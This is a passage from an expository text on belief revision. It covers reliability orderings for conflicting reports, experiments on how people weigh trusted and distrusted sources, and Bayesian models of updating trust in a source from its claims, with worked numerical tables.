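The middle two rows fail the stricter test because the letter that is right in each is also right in the top row, where a second letter is right too. We conclude that the captain and the mate were either both ill or both well. We lost this conclusion under preferred subtheories when we divided the third letter. The stricter test restores it by treating each source as wholly reliable or not, so the test is only as good as that assumption. The test also compares sets of sources without counting the sources in them, so Akai and Connors together do not outweigh Bialetti.

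With a middle class for partly reliable sources, some collections of reports have no division that passes the stricter test. One division may lead to another and eventually back to itself. The method works better when we know that some source is completely reliable, since we can then reject any division in which we trust a source that contradicts it.

An earlier decision can also reveal an ordering. If an editor received the reports a and ¬a ∧ b and published ¬a ∧ b, the editor must have considered the second source more reliable. Liberatore (2014), in *Belief revision by examples*, studies how to recover an ordering from such results. With more than four reports, there may be no ordering to recover, because a result can combine some of the maximal consistent subsets in a way that no ranking produces. Such a result suggests that whoever merged the reports used another method.

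### How people treat their sources

Psychologists have tested whether people revise their beliefs according to the reliability of sources. In *The effects of source trustworthiness and inference type on human belief revision*, Wolf, Rieger and Knauff (2012) gave participants two statements by different kinds of speakers, followed by a fact that could not be true if both statements were. For instance, participants might read that Chris will take the car if he goes to work and that he does not take the car, before learning that he does go to work. They then indicated which of the two statements they believed more.

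Participants believed the "if … then" statement significantly less when the speaker had a distrusted occupation, such as used-car salesman or estate agent, than when the speaker had a trusted one, such as pilot or firefighter, as they should under the ordered logics. But they also believed the statement more when the fact was that Chris goes to work than when the fact was that he does not take the car. The three sentences in conflict are the same in both cases, so the reliability of the speakers cannot explain this difference. Wolf and colleagues explain both findings by people's estimates of how likely Chris is to take the car if he goes to work.

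*Strategies of human belief revision in deductive reasoning*, a thesis from Giessen, reports seven experiments with problems of this kind, three of which varied the trustworthiness of the source. It concludes that people use two strategies at once, one based on probability and the other on *mental models*, the possibilities people picture when they understand a sentence. The strategies speed up a decision when they agree and hamper it when they disagree.

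Other experiments test whether people also change their opinion of a source based on what it claims. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, used short texts about everyday subjects. In one, either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict recommends a remedy for a severe cough. The remedy is either plenty of fluids, which people expect, or valium, which they do not. Some participants rated the claim before and after learning its source, while others rated the source before and after learning its claim. All the scales ran from 0 to 10.

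| Participants | What they rated | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| 99, mostly recruited through a Swedish university | The claim | +1.84 for a reliable source, −0.72 for an unreliable one |
| 131, recruited in the same way | The source | +0.45 for an expected claim, −1.12 for an unexpected one |
| 79, recruited online | The claim | +2.23 for a reliable source, −1.73 for an unreliable one |
| 79, recruited online | The source | +0.51 for an expected claim, −0.20 for an unexpected one |

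The evidence that implausible claims damage a source's credibility is mixed. The first sample showed a clear effect, but the online replication was inconclusive, with plausible values for the effect ranging from −0.64 to +0.22.

In a further experiment, 416 people read that a source had made an expected or an unexpected claim, and then rated a second, neutral claim by the same source. Nobody asked them about the source's reliability, but they rated the second claim 0.64 points higher after an expected first claim than after an unexpected one. This suggests that they had adjusted their trust in the source unprompted.

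The falls in the first and third rows are a problem for the ordered systems. Participants believed a claim *less* once they learned that an unreliable source had made it. An ordered system can ignore a source's claim, but it can't treat the fact that the source made it as evidence against it. Weights based on probability can do this, because a source that is wrong more often than right has a negative weight.

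People can also learn such patterns from experience. Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of mistrust*, asked 123 American adults to judge which of two policies, blue or green, was better on an imaginary planet. On each trial, a news station presented the votes of five experts, and participants learned the right answer after giving their own. They had 28 trials with each of four stations:

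| Station | Chance that an expert votes blue if blue is better | Chance that an expert votes green if green is better |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 75% | 75% |
| Random | 50% | 50% |
| Opposite | 25% | 25% |
| Biased towards blue | 90% | 50% |

By the end, participants followed the helpful station, gave little weight to the random one and did the reverse of what the opposite one recommended. The biased station is harder to judge. If its experts vote three to two for blue, Bayes' rule gives green a probability of 81 per cent, because five experts who each have a 90 per cent chance of recognising a good blue policy would rarely split so evenly. On average, participants were almost undecided in that case, so they had allowed for some of the bias. In a second experiment with less dependable feedback, they still learned about the stations but struggled to detect bias. No single rank could represent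 the biased station, because a five-to-none vote is good evidence for blue while a three-to-two vote is evidence against it.

Learning that a source is unreliable should also make us reconsider what we accepted from it earlier. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes a study by Scofield and Behrend in which a speaker taught four-year-olds a new word for one of two unfamiliar objects. The speaker then misnamed familiar objects, while a second speaker named them correctly and used the new word for the other unfamiliar object. Half of the children switched to the second speaker's meaning. They may have reconsidered the first speaker's lesson, but we would also expect half to switch if they were guessing between the two objects.

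### Is it circular to judge a source by its claims?

If we trust a source less because it made an implausible claim, and then doubt the claim because the source is untrustworthy, we seem to be using the claim as evidence against itself. Bayesians reply that we should revise both opinions together, starting from what we thought before the report.

In a model by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, which Collins and colleagues describe, a reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable source in effect tosses a coin. Suppose we think that a source has a 50 per cent chance of being reliable, and it makes a claim that we consider 10 per cent likely. There are three ways in which this could have happened:

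- The source is reliable and the claim is true: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.
- The source is unreliable, the claim is true and the coin came up right: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025.
- The source is unreliable, the claim is false and the coin came up wrong: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225.

These add up to 0.3. The claim is true in the first two cases, so its probability is now 0.075 / 0.3, or 25 per cent. The source is reliable only in the first, so the probability of that is 0.05 / 0.3, or 17 per cent. The same calculation for more plausible claims gives:

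| Probability of the claim beforehand | Probability of the claim afterwards | Probability that the source is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 17% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 96% | 64% |

In the top row, the source becomes less credible by making the claim, but the claim still becomes more likely than it was. The reasoning would be circular only if we used the report twice. If we assessed the same report again using the source's new reliability of 17 per cent, the probability of the claim would drop from 25 to 13 per cent. Further repetitions would bring it back towards 10 per cent, its value before the report.

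The same reasoning shows that a conflict should sometimes change the reliability ordering. Take the earlier conflict between the radar log, with a reliability of 0.9, and the harbour master, with 0.7, and add independent witnesses who are as reliable as the harbour master and agree with him. If unreliable sources are right half of the time by luck, and we began by thinking a northward course as likely as not, our trust in each source changes as follows (the harbour master counts as the first witness):

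| Witnesses who deny the northward course | Log is reliable | Each witness is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 19% |
| 2 | 35% | 52% |
| 3 | 9% | 75% |

With two or more witnesses, we should instead rank the witnesses above the log for the next question, unless they might all have made the same mistake. An ordered system would still rank the log above them on every later question.

We may also doubt what someone has told us about how a source works. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, study a reasoner who has received such a description but trusts it only to some degree. Let τ be the degree of trust, σ the probability of a signal according to the description, and ρ its probability if the description is wrong. The reasoner applies Bayes' rule using the mixture

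> τσ + (1 − τ)ρ

in place of σ. A signal that the description makes very unlikely then counts against the description itself. Their example is an email in which a colleague asks for money. Such a request is so unusual that we begin to suspect somebody else of writing it.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a ship has run aground, and a lamp shows red. According to the manual, red is nine times as likely if the ship is aground as if it is not. We trust the manual to degree 0.9. If the manual is wrong, the lamp is faulty and has a 1 per cent chance of showing red whether or not the ship is aground. If the manual gives the probabilities of red as 90 per cent with the ship aground and 10 per cent otherwise, we become 90 per cent sure that the ship is aground. If it gives them as 0.09 and 0.01 per cent, we become only 62 per cent sure, and our trust in the manual falls from 0.9 to 0.31.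 With complete trust, only the ratio of nine to one would matter, and we would be 90 per cent sure in both cases.

Noor and Yang cite experimental support for this. In a 2026 study by Saeed, making a signal rarer without changing the ratio changed people's average conclusions. In another, by Hu, 95 per cent of participants behaved as though they were not fully confident in what they had been told about the source of their information.

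The Bayesian reply removes the circularity, but its result depends on our prior beliefs. If one person considers a claim 10 per cent likely and another considers it 90 per cent likely, the same report lowers the first person's trust in the source to 17 per cent and raises the second's to 64 per cent. The two will then rank the source differently for its next report. Collins and colleagues suggest that this contributes to political polarisation, since people come to discount whoever disagrees with them. If we have no opinion about the claim, as in the middle row of the table, we learn nothing about the source from a single report. Schulz and colleagues point out that we can learn whether to trust a source only if we have some feedback or other knowledge about the matters it reports on.
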